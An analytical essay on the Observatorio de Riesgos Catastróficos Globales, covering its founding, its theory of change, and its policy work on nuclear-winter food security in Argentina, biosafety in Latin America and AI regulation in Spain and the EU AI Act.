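# Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales: theory of change, funding and strategy

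## What ORCG is and why it works in Spain and Latin America

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG; in English, Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) is a small non-profit organisation that tries to get governments in Spain and Latin America to prepare for worldwide disasters. ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm human well-being on a worldwide scale, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a major volcanic eruption. ORCG works on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), on biological risks, and on events such as nuclear war that could block out sunlight and ruin harvests. Its staff bring decision-makers together with experts and write evidence-based policy proposals, a method they call "science diplomacy". Three researchers, Juan García, Jaime Sevilla and Ángela María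 Aristizábal, began the work in 2021, and ORCG hired its first team in early 2023.

ORCG has set out most of its reasoning in its theory of change, an account of how its activities should lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The document dates from about the turn of 2024 and lists twenty countries: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Spain, Uruguay and Venezuela. Nineteen are sovereign states in the Americas or Europe where Spanish is the official and majority language. ORCG adds Brazil because of its importance and its closeness to the others in culture, history, language and geography. Together the twenty countries have about 680 million inhabitants.

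### From a Spanish pilot to a paid team

When the founders started the project, García worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people when ordinary farming fails. Sevilla belonged to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Aristizábal to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They announced a Spanish-language website on 14 September 2021, according to *Effective altruism in Spanish*, an index of posts on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. On 1 December, Sevilla (2021) wrote in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* that the three had planned and begun their project over the previous few months. Covid-19 had raised interest in how governments manage risk, and they wanted to use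 that interest while it lasted. They meant to publish authoritative material in Spanish and help the Spanish government find and fix gaps in its preparations.

For their government work, García, Sevilla and Aristizábal say they read the organisation chart of every government department, entered 66 public bodies in a spreadsheet and cut the list to six. They then asked for interviews, explaining that they would use them for an article. Some bodies did not answer at first, but one did, and the founders used that contact to reach others. They suspect that one founder's tie to the University of Cambridge made officials more willing to listen. The resulting report, *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* by Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal (2021), covers the national civil protection directorate, the military emergency unit, the emergency services of the Madrid region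 and of Andalusia, and the city civil protection offices of Madrid and Seville.

One interview led to an invitation from Madrid City Hall, which was updating its municipal emergency plan and asked the three to collaborate. They were about to sign an agreement in December 2021, and a year later *Join Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (Sevilla, 2022) reported that they had signed it. This is the organisation's own account, and the post gives neither the agreement's terms nor any change that the city made to its plan. The agreement shows that a city government was willing to work with researchers it hardly knew, but not that Madrid became better prepared.

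Sevilla wrote the post of 15 December 2022 mainly to recruit researchers, "scientific diplomats", managers and operations staff. He also sought another $733,000 to cover 2023, and named Mexico, Colombia and Chile as the next places for programmes like the Spanish one. By 3 March 2023 he had a team. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023) listed staff mostly from Colombia and Mexico, including an anthropologist, a food engineer and a lawyer with eleven years in the public sector. Jorge Torres Celis, a Colombian geologist, coordinated the work. Guillem Bas, from Spain, joined as an intern and later became AI policy lead. The March plan changed the list of countries and chose them by subject, singling out Argentina and Uruguay for work on food and Spain for work on AI regulation.

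The team reported to a board of two, Sevilla and García, with Aristizábal as an adviser. Sevilla, who also helps to run Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, describes himself on his personal website as director of ORCG. The organisation first used the name of its website, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), and was still asking for donations under that name in August 2023. It was using the new name by 14 December, the date of its review of the year, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (Torres, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023). The review dates the organisation's start to February 2023, which leaves out the Spanish pilot. *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, which introduces an ORCG report to the Global Challenges Foundation's readers, gives the same date in nearly the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

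### The case for a regional organisation

In 2021 Sevilla briefly gave two reasons for choosing Spain. All three founders spoke Spanish, two were Spanish and one lived in Spain, so they shared a language, a culture and a context with Spanish public servants. Work outside the United Kingdom and the United States also seemed relatively neglected. Sevilla mentioned Latin America only as a long-term hope.

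A year later, Sevilla (2022) gave more weight to local knowledge in *A digression about area-specific work in LatAm*. He complained that funders and others had repeatedly discouraged two Spanish-speaking organisers from doing research in their own fields, and that one grantmaker had suggested translation instead, while outsiders with no experience of the region were encouraged to run projects there. He added that grassroots efforts by dedicated professionals are disproportionately likely to succeed, but his only evidence was these cases, which he called isolated.

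ORCG made its full argument for the region only in its theory of change, after it had settled on the region. It describes a careful procedure for choosing countries, with decision matrices, expert consultation and a check on political will, but the founders' language and contacts had already determined the twenty countries it chooses from. That order doesn't make the argument wrong, since people who can get an interview with a Spanish emergency director have a good reason to start in Spain. But ORCG wrote its general case to support a choice it had already made, and that document never compares the region with others, such as South-East Asia.

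ORCG starts from two claims about global catastrophic risks. The first is that most of them can originate anywhere, so countries must work together on prevention. The second is that no country can protect all of humanity, so each must be ready to protect its own citizens. The second claim holds almost everywhere. Uruguay, for example, would need a plan to feed its people even after a nuclear war between other countries. The first claim fits the region better for new diseases than for nuclear war or AI. ORCG cites research that places Central and South America among the world's main hotspots for emerging infections, and it counts three laboratories of the highest containment level in Brazil and Argentina. But none of the twenty countries has nuclear weapons, and companies elsewhere build the most advanced AI models.

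ORCG also argues that its regions are neglected, because most organisations that work on global catastrophic risk are in the English-speaking world and, to a lesser extent, in central and northern Europe. Where fewer people have taken up the good opportunities, one more organisation should achieve more. ORCG gives no count of organisations, but outsiders describe AI safety in Latin America as a thin field. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher's 2026 map of the region, lists ORCG's Spanish-language work among the important efforts. It shows no university laboratory for technical AI safety and no government AI safety institute in operation, and the region's two best-known training programmes have closed. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick off*, written by the founders of a newer network, also calls the region's efforts isolated and underfunded.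 Still, ORCG can no longer assume that nobody else is working there, since Buenos Aires now has a community of a couple of hundred people and Brazil has groups of its own.

ORCG argues that the region needs a local organisation, not just translated advice from a think tank abroad, because proposals must suit each country's institutions, resources and aims, and generic advice can be useless or even harmful. The best support for this comes from the pilot. In *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants*, Sevilla, García and Aristizábal (2021) report that Spanish law fixes the list of risks for which civil protection must write special plans, so adding one takes a new law. Regional and municipal services, however, may plan for further risks on their own authority, as Andalusia has done for environmental damage to its coast. A foreign adviser who didn't know this might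 have sent a model plan for nuclear winter to the national directorate, which could not add that risk to the list itself.

Messages must also fit their audience, and ORCG insists that this requires understanding the listener's interests, motives and needs as well as speaking their language. That is plausible, but it weakens the founders' original reason outside Spain, because a Spaniard shares a language with an official in Buenos Aires but may share little of the context. Hiring Colombians and Mexicans solved part of the problem, but the team's first report was about food security in Argentina, and none of the staff presented in March 2023 came from there.

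ORCG's remaining reason for specialising is that officials pay proper attention only to people they trust, and trust depends on contacts built and maintained over time. The Spanish interviews, in which one reply led to others, fit this well. But if the Cambridge connection also helped, some of the founders' credibility came from abroad.

ORCG's final argument is about scale. It sees an excellent opportunity in twenty countries and 680 million people with a common language, but more than 200 million of those people, close to a third, are Brazilians, who speak Portuguese. The argument is also in tension with ORCG's previous one, because if every proposal must fit one country's laws and every network of contacts belongs to one capital, covering twenty countries means doing much of the work twenty times. A shared language mainly saves effort before proposals are adapted to each country, on background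 reports, teaching material, a directory of experts, and interviews with officials, which the same staff can conduct in Madrid or Santiago without an interpreter.

There are some ways for policy to spread from one country to another. According to Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, governments in the region have held AI policy summits since 2023 and approved a joint roadmap with the Montevideo Declaration of 2024. AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia also all used the European Union's AI Act as their template, according to the Brazilian map. This supports ORCG's case for working in Spain, which has a say in European law, more than its case for working in Spanish, since Portuguese-speaking Brazil borrowed from the Act as readily as the others.

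### Neglect without influence

Neglect raises the value of extra work only if the work can change something. One common way to estimate that value is to multiply the good that solving the problem would do, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and the percentage increase that one more organisation would bring. Neglect raises only the third figure. Where a government has no influence over a risk, the second figure is near zero, so extra work there has little value, however few people are doing it.

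The founders met this problem early. When a reader asked how open Spanish civil protection was to planning for global catastrophes, Sevilla answered that, as of November 2021, it would not consider plans for specific ones. Officials cared about general resilience and had "no patience for hypotheticals". At least one senior official thought a plan for solar storms was possible, but only with a coordinated European response. Sevilla offered this as opinion and noted that other bodies, such as the national security system, might think differently. The officials the founders knew best were friendly and keen to improve their service, but they were unwilling, and not quite able, to do what the founders most wanted. For this one institution, the interviews suggest that the field was empty because little could be done in it, rather than because nobody had tried.

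The doubt is stronger for AI. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the region's countries as consumers with little influence over computing power, access to models or the rules for deploying them. One commenter, who had considered the options for people starting careers in Chile, wrote that there is generally no strong case for the impact of local projects, and that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, the United Kingdom or the European Union. This objection doesn't apply to Spain, which belongs to the EU and held the presidency of its Council during the last stretch of negotiations on the AI Act in 2023. The paper also gives a reason to work in Latin America, which is that AI models' safeguards work less well in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages, so researchers who speak them can find faults that matter everywhere. But that reason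 supports technical research, and ORCG mainly advises governments.

Food and disease are easier cases because a government can act at home without waiting for the United States or China, so ORCG can argue with some confidence that neglect of these fields makes its work there valuable. Argentina and Uruguay could not stop a nuclear war between other countries, but according to climate modelling that ORCG cites, they would keep relatively good conditions for feeding their own people. Their governments would decide what to plant, store and export. National health ministries are likewise responsible for disease surveillance.

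ORCG argues that because it identified so many opportunities in only nine months, it has probably left many more undiscovered, and that the same is likely true of practically the whole world. Its quick success is some evidence that many opportunities remain, but people tend to find the most visible ones first, so the early rate of discovery exaggerates what will follow. The team also had ideas about where to look. In December 2022, before ORCG existed, Sevilla listed food supplies in a nuclear winter, biosecurity networks in Latin America and Spain's role as a testing ground for AI regulation as work that particularly excited him. A year later ORCG presented opportunities in the same three fields, where its nine months of work had produced specific openings such as the chance to contribute to Argentina's new disaster plan.

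Extending the conclusion to the rest of the world is even harder to justify. The founders began with a country they knew, and they were drawn to Argentina and Uruguay because most other countries would fare worse without sunlight. Results from these countries are therefore weak evidence of what a newcomer would find in a country chosen for neither reason. To test the inference, ORCG would have to record the opportunities it examined and dropped as well as those it pursued, and then check whether it found opportunities at the same rate in countries where it had no initial advantage.

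## How ORCG chooses among AI, biological and nuclear risks

ORCG says it balances a rigorous process with pursuing strategic opportunities as they come up. According to its *Teoría de Cambio* (theory of change), staff analyse each country's comparative advantages and vulnerabilities, draw up decision matrices, consult experts, and judge political will in meetings with officials and other interested parties. In 2023 they looked for places where a threat might originate, countries that would suffer most from it, and countries unusually well placed to deal with it.

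A decision matrix is a table that lists options in rows and criteria in columns. Someone scores each option on each criterion, multiplies the scores by weights that reflect each criterion's importance, and adds up the results. The weights can easily determine the outcome, especially here, because one of ORCG's criteria favors countries that a disaster would hit hard and another favors countries that would come through it fairly well. Almost any country could therefore rank first under some set of weights.

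ORCG does not appear to have published any matrix, weights or scores. Torres and colleagues' list of its 2023 output includes reports, papers, policy briefs, videos and infographics, but no matrix. So nobody outside ORCG can check the ranking or see which countries nearly made it. Political will is even harder to check, because the staff judge it from their impressions of people who agreed to meet them.

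The only public ranking of countries comes from a reader who commented on ORCG's March 2023 team introduction. The commenter estimated the long-term benefit of preventing food shocks in each country after a loss of sunlight. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico took the top three places in Latin America at all six levels of severity, which supports ORCG's choice of Argentina but not its choice of Uruguay.

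The procedure also explains the choice of countries better than the choice of risks. ORCG had already chosen its three risks by March 2023, when it called them provisional. It later explained the choice in its report on Latin America, which the Global Challenges Foundation also published. It argued that scientists and politicians have generally neglected these risks, or at least the angle from which ORCG approaches them. The qualification is needed because pandemics have not been a neglected subject since Covid-19.

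The report's survey of national disaster plans gives this argument some support. Only the plans of Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics, and they did so briefly. None of the five countries ranked highest in a regional index of AI governance had included AI risks in its disaster plan. No Latin American country had a specific plan for feeding its people without normal sunlight, and ORCG found no government anywhere that had published guidance on the climate effects of a nuclear war.

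### Nuclear war as a food problem

ORCG's work on nuclear war focuses mainly on farming. In an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, particles in the upper atmosphere block much of the sunlight. After a nuclear war, these particles would be soot from burning cities. Temperatures and rainfall would fall worldwide for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

Like a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or asteroid impact could severely damage world farming. *Resiliencia agrícola en América Latina* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues), a policy brief that ORCG wrote with ALLFED, puts the chance per century at about 10% for a nuclear war, about one in six for a very large eruption and 0.01% for a large asteroid. An eruption is the most likely of the three, but the eruption of Tambora in 1815 caused famine and a "year without a summer", not the collapse of world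 farming. Most of ORCG's case for preparing therefore depends on nuclear war.

The main evidence is a study by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who ran six nuclear-war scenarios through models of climate, crops and fisheries. In the mildest scenario, a limited war between India and Pakistan puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and calories from the main crops fall by 7%, a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. In the worst scenario, a war between the United States, its allies and Russia produces 150 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fall by about 90%, and more than five billion people could die. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and adapt very little, apart from eating some of the grain now fed to animals. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, contrasts these figures with the work of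 Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects.

ORCG bases its favourable view of Argentina and Uruguay on Xia's study, but the main article tabulates losses only for the nine nuclear-armed states, and the figures for other countries are in a supplement. In the worst scenario, most countries would have too little food to keep people alive, and Xia and colleagues single out Australia as the exception.

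The policy brief is also less reassuring about Argentina. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues estimate that with 150 million tonnes of soot and no adaptation, Argentina, Paraguay, Chile, Brazil and Colombia would all produce too little food to meet their people's basic needs, and more than 120 million people could die. They do not list Uruguay, the sixth country they studied, among those that would fall short. Even 5 million tonnes of soot could kill up to a million Colombians.

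Argentina's advantage therefore depends heavily on preparation. The brief proposes that governments turn animal feed and biofuel crops into food, move crops to better land, and expand seaweed farming. It also suggests building factories that make sugar from plant fibre or protein from methane. ORCG and ALLFED estimate that measures like these could allow Argentina to feed itself and export enough to save more than 250 million people from famine, several times its own population. But the exports would help only if trade survived the catastrophe, and Xia and colleagues assume it would not. ORCG's proposal for regional agreements to keep essential farm supplies moving is therefore central to the plan.

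None of this makes nuclear war less likely. In its regional report, ORCG praises the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which in 1967 made Latin America the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a large, densely populated area, but none of the report's proposals concerns disarmament. The Global Challenges Foundation writes in its summary that the report recommends contributing to nuclear disarmament, which goes further than ORCG's text. ORCG may have left disarmament out because it is interested in neglected angles. Diplomats have worked on disarmament for decades, but hardly anyone has planned for how a nuclear war would affect harvests.

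### Disease hotspots and laboratories

ORCG's regional case on natural outbreaks starts with geography. Besides the research on hotspots for emerging infections, ORCG cites a 2017 study by Olival and colleagues, which it reads as showing that the Caribbean coast has the greatest variety of viruses that can pass from wild mammals to humans. Maps of this kind suggest where a new disease might start, but not whether an additional surveillance programme would catch it.

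ORCG's work in Guatemala partly fills that gap, since it found that naturally emerging diseases in the region had received too little attention and money. ORCG's regional report also offers some evidence that preparation helps. Countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, had fewer excess deaths from Covid-19. Mexico, Chile, Peru, Argentina and Panama score highest in Latin America. Guatemala is not among them, and its high hazard and weaker defences make it a sensible place to work.

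The other argument concerns accidents. The World Health Organization sorts laboratories into four levels of biological safety, with the strictest precautions at the fourth. ORCG counts 44 laboratories at the top two levels: three at the fourth, in Brazil and Argentina, four at an enhanced third level and 37 at the ordinary third level. It adds that the region lacks standard rules for them and does not collect data on them uniformly. The chance of a leak depends much more on what staff handle and how carefully they work than on the number of laboratories. But a leak from any one of them could be serious, and a national health ministry can introduce missing regulations itself.

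ORCG says less about why the region matters for deliberate attacks. It recommends exercises for such attacks and for engineered pandemics, and notes that in 2023 the Pan American Health Organization first included a biological threat in its regional disaster drill for Central America and the Dominican Republic.

### Spain, diplomacy and AI

The case for working on AI risk rests mostly on roles that Spain's government held for a limited time. *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), which ORCG published under its former name, explains one of them. Spain was to host a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test how to comply with new rules before the rules take effect. The sandbox would last about three years and be the first practical test of the EU's AI Act. Officials would adjust their guidance as they learned, and annual reports would assess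 the effectiveness and cost of different approaches.

ORCG hoped that the effects would reach well beyond Spain through the "Brussels effect". Large companies want to sell in Europe, so they have a reason to build products that meet European rules and offer the same products elsewhere. If advice to Spanish officials improved the guidance, the improvement might spread this way. Each step is plausible, but the chain is long, and regulators would learn little about the most advanced models from a trial that mainly attracted small Spanish firms.

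Spain also held the six-month presidency of the EU Council in 2023, which meant it chaired the member states' negotiations. ORCG considers Spain's commitment to regulating general-purpose models, and its mediation with the European Parliament, crucial to the agreement on the AI Act. The presidency was a strong reason to work in Madrid that year, but it ended at about the time ORCG wrote this assessment.

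For Latin America, ORCG points to diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2023, every country in Latin America and the Caribbean except Nicaragua, Grenada and Dominica signed the Belén Communiqué, which calls for a binding treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. Later that year, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico co-sponsored the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on the subject. This shows the region's governments can act together on a military technology that most of them don't build. It is weaker evidence that they could influence the companies developing general-purpose AI, since a government can argue for a weapons treaty without knowing much about testing AI models.

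ORCG (2024) later gave five reasons why Latin America might become more important in AI governance. The region could attract companies that provide computing power, draw on its diplomatic tradition, face AI risks that affect whole societies, supply technical talent, and pass influential regulation. Computing power would best answer the objection that the region has little control over AI, and ORCG's regional report offers a little evidence for it, mentioning investments by Microsoft and Google in Uruguay in 2023. But a country that hosts a data centre controls its land, electricity and permits, not necessarily the models that run there, and a company that dislikes the terms may be able to build elsewhere. Societal risks are a reason to protect people in the region, but they don't give it influence over AI.

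### Two choices, run through the criteria

Argentina meets most of the stated criteria for food security work. ORCG credits it and Uruguay with a temperate climate, a diversified economy, social and political stability, and resilient infrastructure and supply chains. Argentina is not especially vulnerable to ordinary disasters. It ranks 121st of 191 countries on the 2023 INFORM Risk Index, where 1st means most at risk, while Colombia ranks 30th. But without a plan, Argentines would go hungry in the worst nuclear winter, so the country has a need as well as an advantage. Expert advice was easy to get because García worked at ALLFED. The evidence of political will is that the government, which was drafting a new disaster plan, accepted ORCG's contribution, though only after ORCG had picked the country.

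Spain qualifies for AI work for a different reason, a temporary political advantage. Vulnerability plays almost no part in the choice, because ORCG identifies no harm from AI that would fall on Spaniards more than on other Europeans. ORCG interviewed experts and mapped the relevant institutions for its 2023 report. Political will was clear, since Spain had begun preparing its AI regulatory sandbox before ORCG had a team. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, also wrote the report's foreword.

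Both choices would look much worse if the countries were swapped. Argentina has no vote on European law, and Spain would be an unlikely source of food for other countries because it lies in the northern middle latitudes, where Xia and colleagues expect much heavier crop losses. ORCG is therefore choosing each risk together with a country that can do something about it. If it ranked risks by total danger alone, it would put the same risk first in both countries.

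Choosing a risk and a country together is sensible for a small organisation, which has to work with the governments that will listen. But ORCG still needs a rough idea of how large each risk is. Suppose work in one country could cut a risk by 10% and work in another could cut a different risk by 1%. The second project would prevent more harm if its risk were more than ten times as large. ORCG offers no comparison of the size of the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear winter, so its criteria can explain why Argentina suits food work and Spain suits AI work, but not how to divide a budget between them. Funders partly decided that division, and at the end of 2024 only the AI work had money for the following year.

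### General risk management and its critics

By 2024 ORCG had a fourth line of work, which it calls improving risk management systems. It lists this line alongside the other three without saying why it added it. The main product was a new edition of the regional report, with a foreword by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. Staff were also preparing a handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging critical risks. The regional report first came out in 2023, so the new line seems to be largely a name for work ORCG was already doing.

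The report does argue for such work. Disasters interact, and different ones can have the same consequences, such as broken supply chains, so a government that prepares for each hazard separately will duplicate effort and miss connections. Planners also tend to concentrate on familiar, local and immediate threats. ORCG may have had a practical reason too, since the Spanish officials' interest in 2021 had been in general resilience.

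ORCG proposes that countries adopt a standard method for national risk assessments and review the assumptions behind them, such as the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 5% a year, a disaster fifty years away counts about 9% as much as the same disaster today, and at 1% it counts about 61% as much. An official can therefore greatly reduce the weight given to a distant catastrophe without changing its estimated probability. ORCG also wants ministries to manage the risks in their own fields, the national disaster agency to supervise them, and an independent commission to audit the results.

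One reader found the report's choice of subjects hard to follow. In an EA Forum comment repeating points already emailed to ORCG, the reader argued that the definition of a global catastrophic risk was loose enough to include the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the report covered science diplomacy, local disasters and insurance, but it didn't explain why it left out conflict, extreme global warming and other risks with cascading effects. The reader pointed out that the El Niño event of 1876–79 killed some 30 to 50 million people, while Tambora, ORCG's historical example, killed no more than 250,000. ORCG does not appear to have replied publicly.

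ORCG's emphasis on neglected risks partly explains what it leaves out. Climate change already has large institutions, treaties and budgets, so a team of ORCG's size would probably add little. Leaving out conflict is harder to justify by ORCG's own reasoning. ORCG treats the region's diplomacy on autonomous weapons as a reason to work on AI there, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco is at least as good a reason to work on nuclear diplomacy.

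The complaint about ordinary disasters is fair for only some of the proposals. Better risk assessments and clearer responsibilities would help with a flood, but they would also give a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic a place in the national plan. Insurance is less suited to such catastrophes, though ORCG proposes a programme, backed by reinsurance, that would cover even threats to the well-being of most of humanity. Insurance works because people who escape a disaster help to pay those who don't, and the reader doubted that any existing system could survive such a large loss of world output. In a global famine, few people would be unaffected and able to pay, and money would not replace the missing food.

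The same reader noticed that the report barely mentions Brazil and Mexico, which together have more than half of the region's people and economic output, and that its appendix of existing initiatives includes no Brazilian policies. Its table of national disaster plans also omits Brazil. This is a serious gap in a document meant to show where the region's systems need work.

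## How ORCG expects research to become policy

ORCG wants its work to have two results. The more important is that governments adopt policies to prevent global catastrophes or limit the damage. The other is more research on these risks, particularly in Spanish. In its theory of change, ORCG describes five steps towards the first result:

1. Get the subject onto the political agenda. ORCG looks for policy windows, limited periods in which a government is open to a proposal, for example because it is rewriting a national plan.
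2. Help officials understand it. Many of them have never met the idea of a global catastrophic risk, and ORCG thinks they need some teaching before they can make informed decisions.
3. Put it into law, a national disaster plan or another official strategy.
4. See that the government carries the policy out. ORCG means to follow up, because a document alone may change nothing.
5. Spread the policy to other countries, which may copy a measure once it is well established.

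The order is sensible, but a proposal can fail at any step. If each step had an even chance of success, governments would carry out only one proposal in sixteen, and one in thirty-two would spread abroad. These odds are illustrative, because ORCG gives none. It also sets no deadlines or measures of success, though it promises to review the theory regularly. The lack of deadlines and measures matters because the early steps are the easiest to claim as successes, yet they make nobody safer until a government changes what it does. For example, an official who agrees to a meeting has arguably put the subject on an agenda.

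### Reports, briefs and papers

ORCG matches its products to audiences rather than to steps, but the steps each product likely serves are fairly clear. Reports are the longest documents, and staff write them partly to learn a new subject and work out how to intervene. Policy briefs condense the main findings into practical advice for the leaders of Spanish-speaking institutions, which helps both to raise a subject and to get it into a plan. Workshops and presentations help officials understand and apply the findings, and infographics summarise them visually. Academic papers and conference talks are for researchers and other specialists.

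ORCG does not list any product for checking whether a government carries out the policies it adopts. That work usually takes years of contact with the same ministry, which is hard for a small organisation with short-term funding.

Through its research, ORCG also wants to advance knowledge of global catastrophic risks, encourage people in the region to make careers in the field, and strengthen its own credibility. It expects papers in indexed journals to improve its reputation and therefore its relations with officials. ORCG (2023) reports that it had written four academic papers by December 2023, three of which journals had accepted. One was *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, by Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, which models ways for Argentina to avoid famine. Another reviewed 36 studies of AI risk and, according to ORCG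 (2024), found a need to bridge the gap between present and future harms and to study more closely how AI could lead to a catastrophe.

These papers are a real addition to the work available in Spanish, but there is less evidence that they impress officials. In Argentina, ORCG made its best contact through a report and interviews, months before a journal published the food paper.

### Argentina: the chapter and the final plan

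ORCG's first report, which it published under the name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, was *Seguridad alimentaria en Argentina en caso de un Escenario de Reducción Abrupta* (2023). Staff reviewed the scientific literature, mapped the relevant institutions and held eleven interviews with experts and Argentine risk officials. The decision matrix for choosing Argentina, published in an appendix, compares Latin American countries on indicators such as supply chains, political stability and food production.

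The report has eight main recommendations. Some concern farming and food factories, and ORCG later repeated them in its regional policy brief. Others concern running the country during the emergency, when the government would need water supply plans, a legal basis for rationing stored food, open trade and a single communication strategy. ORCG also named the departments that could write a response plan and asked for an interdepartmental working group.

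In June 2023 Silvia La Ruffa, executive secretary of Argentina's national system for risk management and civil protection, signed a foreword to the report. In it she noted that a sudden loss of sunlight was outside the scope of the national disaster plan. She invited ORCG to join the official register of associations working on risk, and through it a civil-society advisory council. She also hoped the recommendations would feed into the new plan for 2024–2030, which nineteen technical commissions were then drafting.

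The foreword is the best outside evidence for ORCG's influence in Argentina. ORCG printed it, but a named official responsible for the plan signed it. It shows that the subject had reached that official's agenda. The official offers ORCG a way to take part but does not promise that the plan will cover the subject.

In a fundraising post that summer, ORCG announced that it had joined the register and would contribute a section on sunlight loss to the plan, which would "consequently be the world's first" to have one (Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, 2023). By December it was making a narrower claim, that a chapter on extreme food catastrophes had gone into the working manual of Technical Commission No. 7, which dealt with information and risk scenarios. This falls short of a national plan, because a commission's working manual doesn't commit the government to anything. ORCG is the only source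 for the chapter's inclusion.

The plan took more than two further years. Argentina changed government in December 2023, and officials presented a revised plan to the national risk council in August 2025. The Ministerio de Seguridad Nacional's *Resolución 334/2026* (2026) approved the plan, which now covers 2025–2029, on 14 April 2026.

The final *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres 2025-2029* (Gobierno de Argentina, 2026) contains nothing on sunlight loss, nuclear winter or extreme food catastrophes, and it doesn't name ORCG. Its ten themes are weather and flood hazards, landslides, volcanoes, earthquakes, technological accidents, fires, droughts, communication and risk scenarios, resilient communities, and the economy.

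Even the closest passages are very different from what ORCG proposed. The volcano chapter covers eruptions in Argentina, ash blowing in from Chile, and emergency stocks of food and water for people nearby, but not an eruption that ruins harvests worldwide. The drought chapter covers monitoring, early warning and regional vulnerability. The commission that now covers risk scenarios mainly has to provide a single digital tool for tracking hazards across the country.

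However, the plan also covers at least one kind of worldwide disaster. It lists pandemics among the threats in every region and calls for health-service protocols to deal with them. This makes it harder to explain the absence of nuclear winter by the plan's format alone.

The change of government may explain why ORCG's chapter is not in the plan. The Argentine government says it revised the draft to fit a wider restructuring of the state, changed which public bodies took part, and merged subjects to make the commissions more efficient. The number of commissions fell from nineteen to ten. But the public record does not show whether officials removed ORCG's chapter then or had never put it forward for the plan.

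La Ruffa's foreword confirms that ORCG got the subject onto the agenda in Argentina. ORCG may also have helped some officials understand the risk. In 2024 it listed a tabletop exercise on Argentine food security, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined emergency, but it did not say who took part or what they learned. ORCG did not achieve its stated aim of getting the subject into the national plan, which was the most important test of this work.

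ORCG will have other chances to influence policy, because the commissions are to write yearly programmes and the government proposes a mid-term report on the plan in 2026–27. Funding could still be difficult to get, since the plan describes its prevention fund in conditional terms and a 2024 decree abolished a separate emergency fund. ORCG would also need new allies, because the head of the federal emergency agency (Agencia Federal de Emergencias) now holds the post of executive secretary. ORCG's theory relies on trust built through personal contacts, but the government of its most useful known contact in Argentina left office before the plan was finished.

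### Europe: from the sandbox to the AI Act

ORCG began its European work with Spain's trial of the AI Act. *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain* suggested outside audits, checks on the most advanced models, a database of incidents, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The fuller report of June 2023, which ORCG published under the name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, made nine recommendations. The additions included stronger legal duties for the original developers, emergency plans for withdrawing harmful products, and rules for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses.

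In his foreword, Ibán García del Blanco praises the report as an excellent step towards making people aware of AI's risks, which shows that a member of the European Parliament was willing to support ORCG's work in public. But he does not discuss the nine recommendations, and the foreword is not evidence that the officials running the Spanish trial used them.

ORCG then tried to influence the Act directly. In *RCG Position Paper* (October 2023), Bas addressed the negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission about two months before they reached a deal on the final text. The paper offered draft wording that they could copy, which is useful to negotiators who are short of time and helps them move from understanding a problem to writing a law.

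Its central proposal concerned "frontier" models, the most capable foundation models. Bas wanted to identify them at first by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it generally perform better. Bas suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which seven models exceeded at the time. Smaller developers would be exempt from the strictest duties, so lawmakers could demand more of the few companies above the threshold.

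Bas also described the weaknesses of this measure. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and some specialised systems, such as drug discovery models, can be dangerous even with little compute. Bas therefore wanted regulators to update the threshold and use other tests alongside it.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 resembles the paper in several ways, but it is weaker on independent oversight.

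| Bas's proposal | The final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Strict duties for models above an initial threshold of 10²⁴ operations | Presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change the threshold |
| Evaluation by independent experts | Evaluation and adversarial testing, which developers may do themselves |
| Risk management throughout a model's life | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
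| Control over access, usage logs and emergency plans | Developers must track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, with no specific duty to keep usage logs for these models |
| An independent AI Office with its own legal personality | An AI Office inside the European Commission |
| No open-source exemption for frontier models | No open-source exemption for models with systemic risk |

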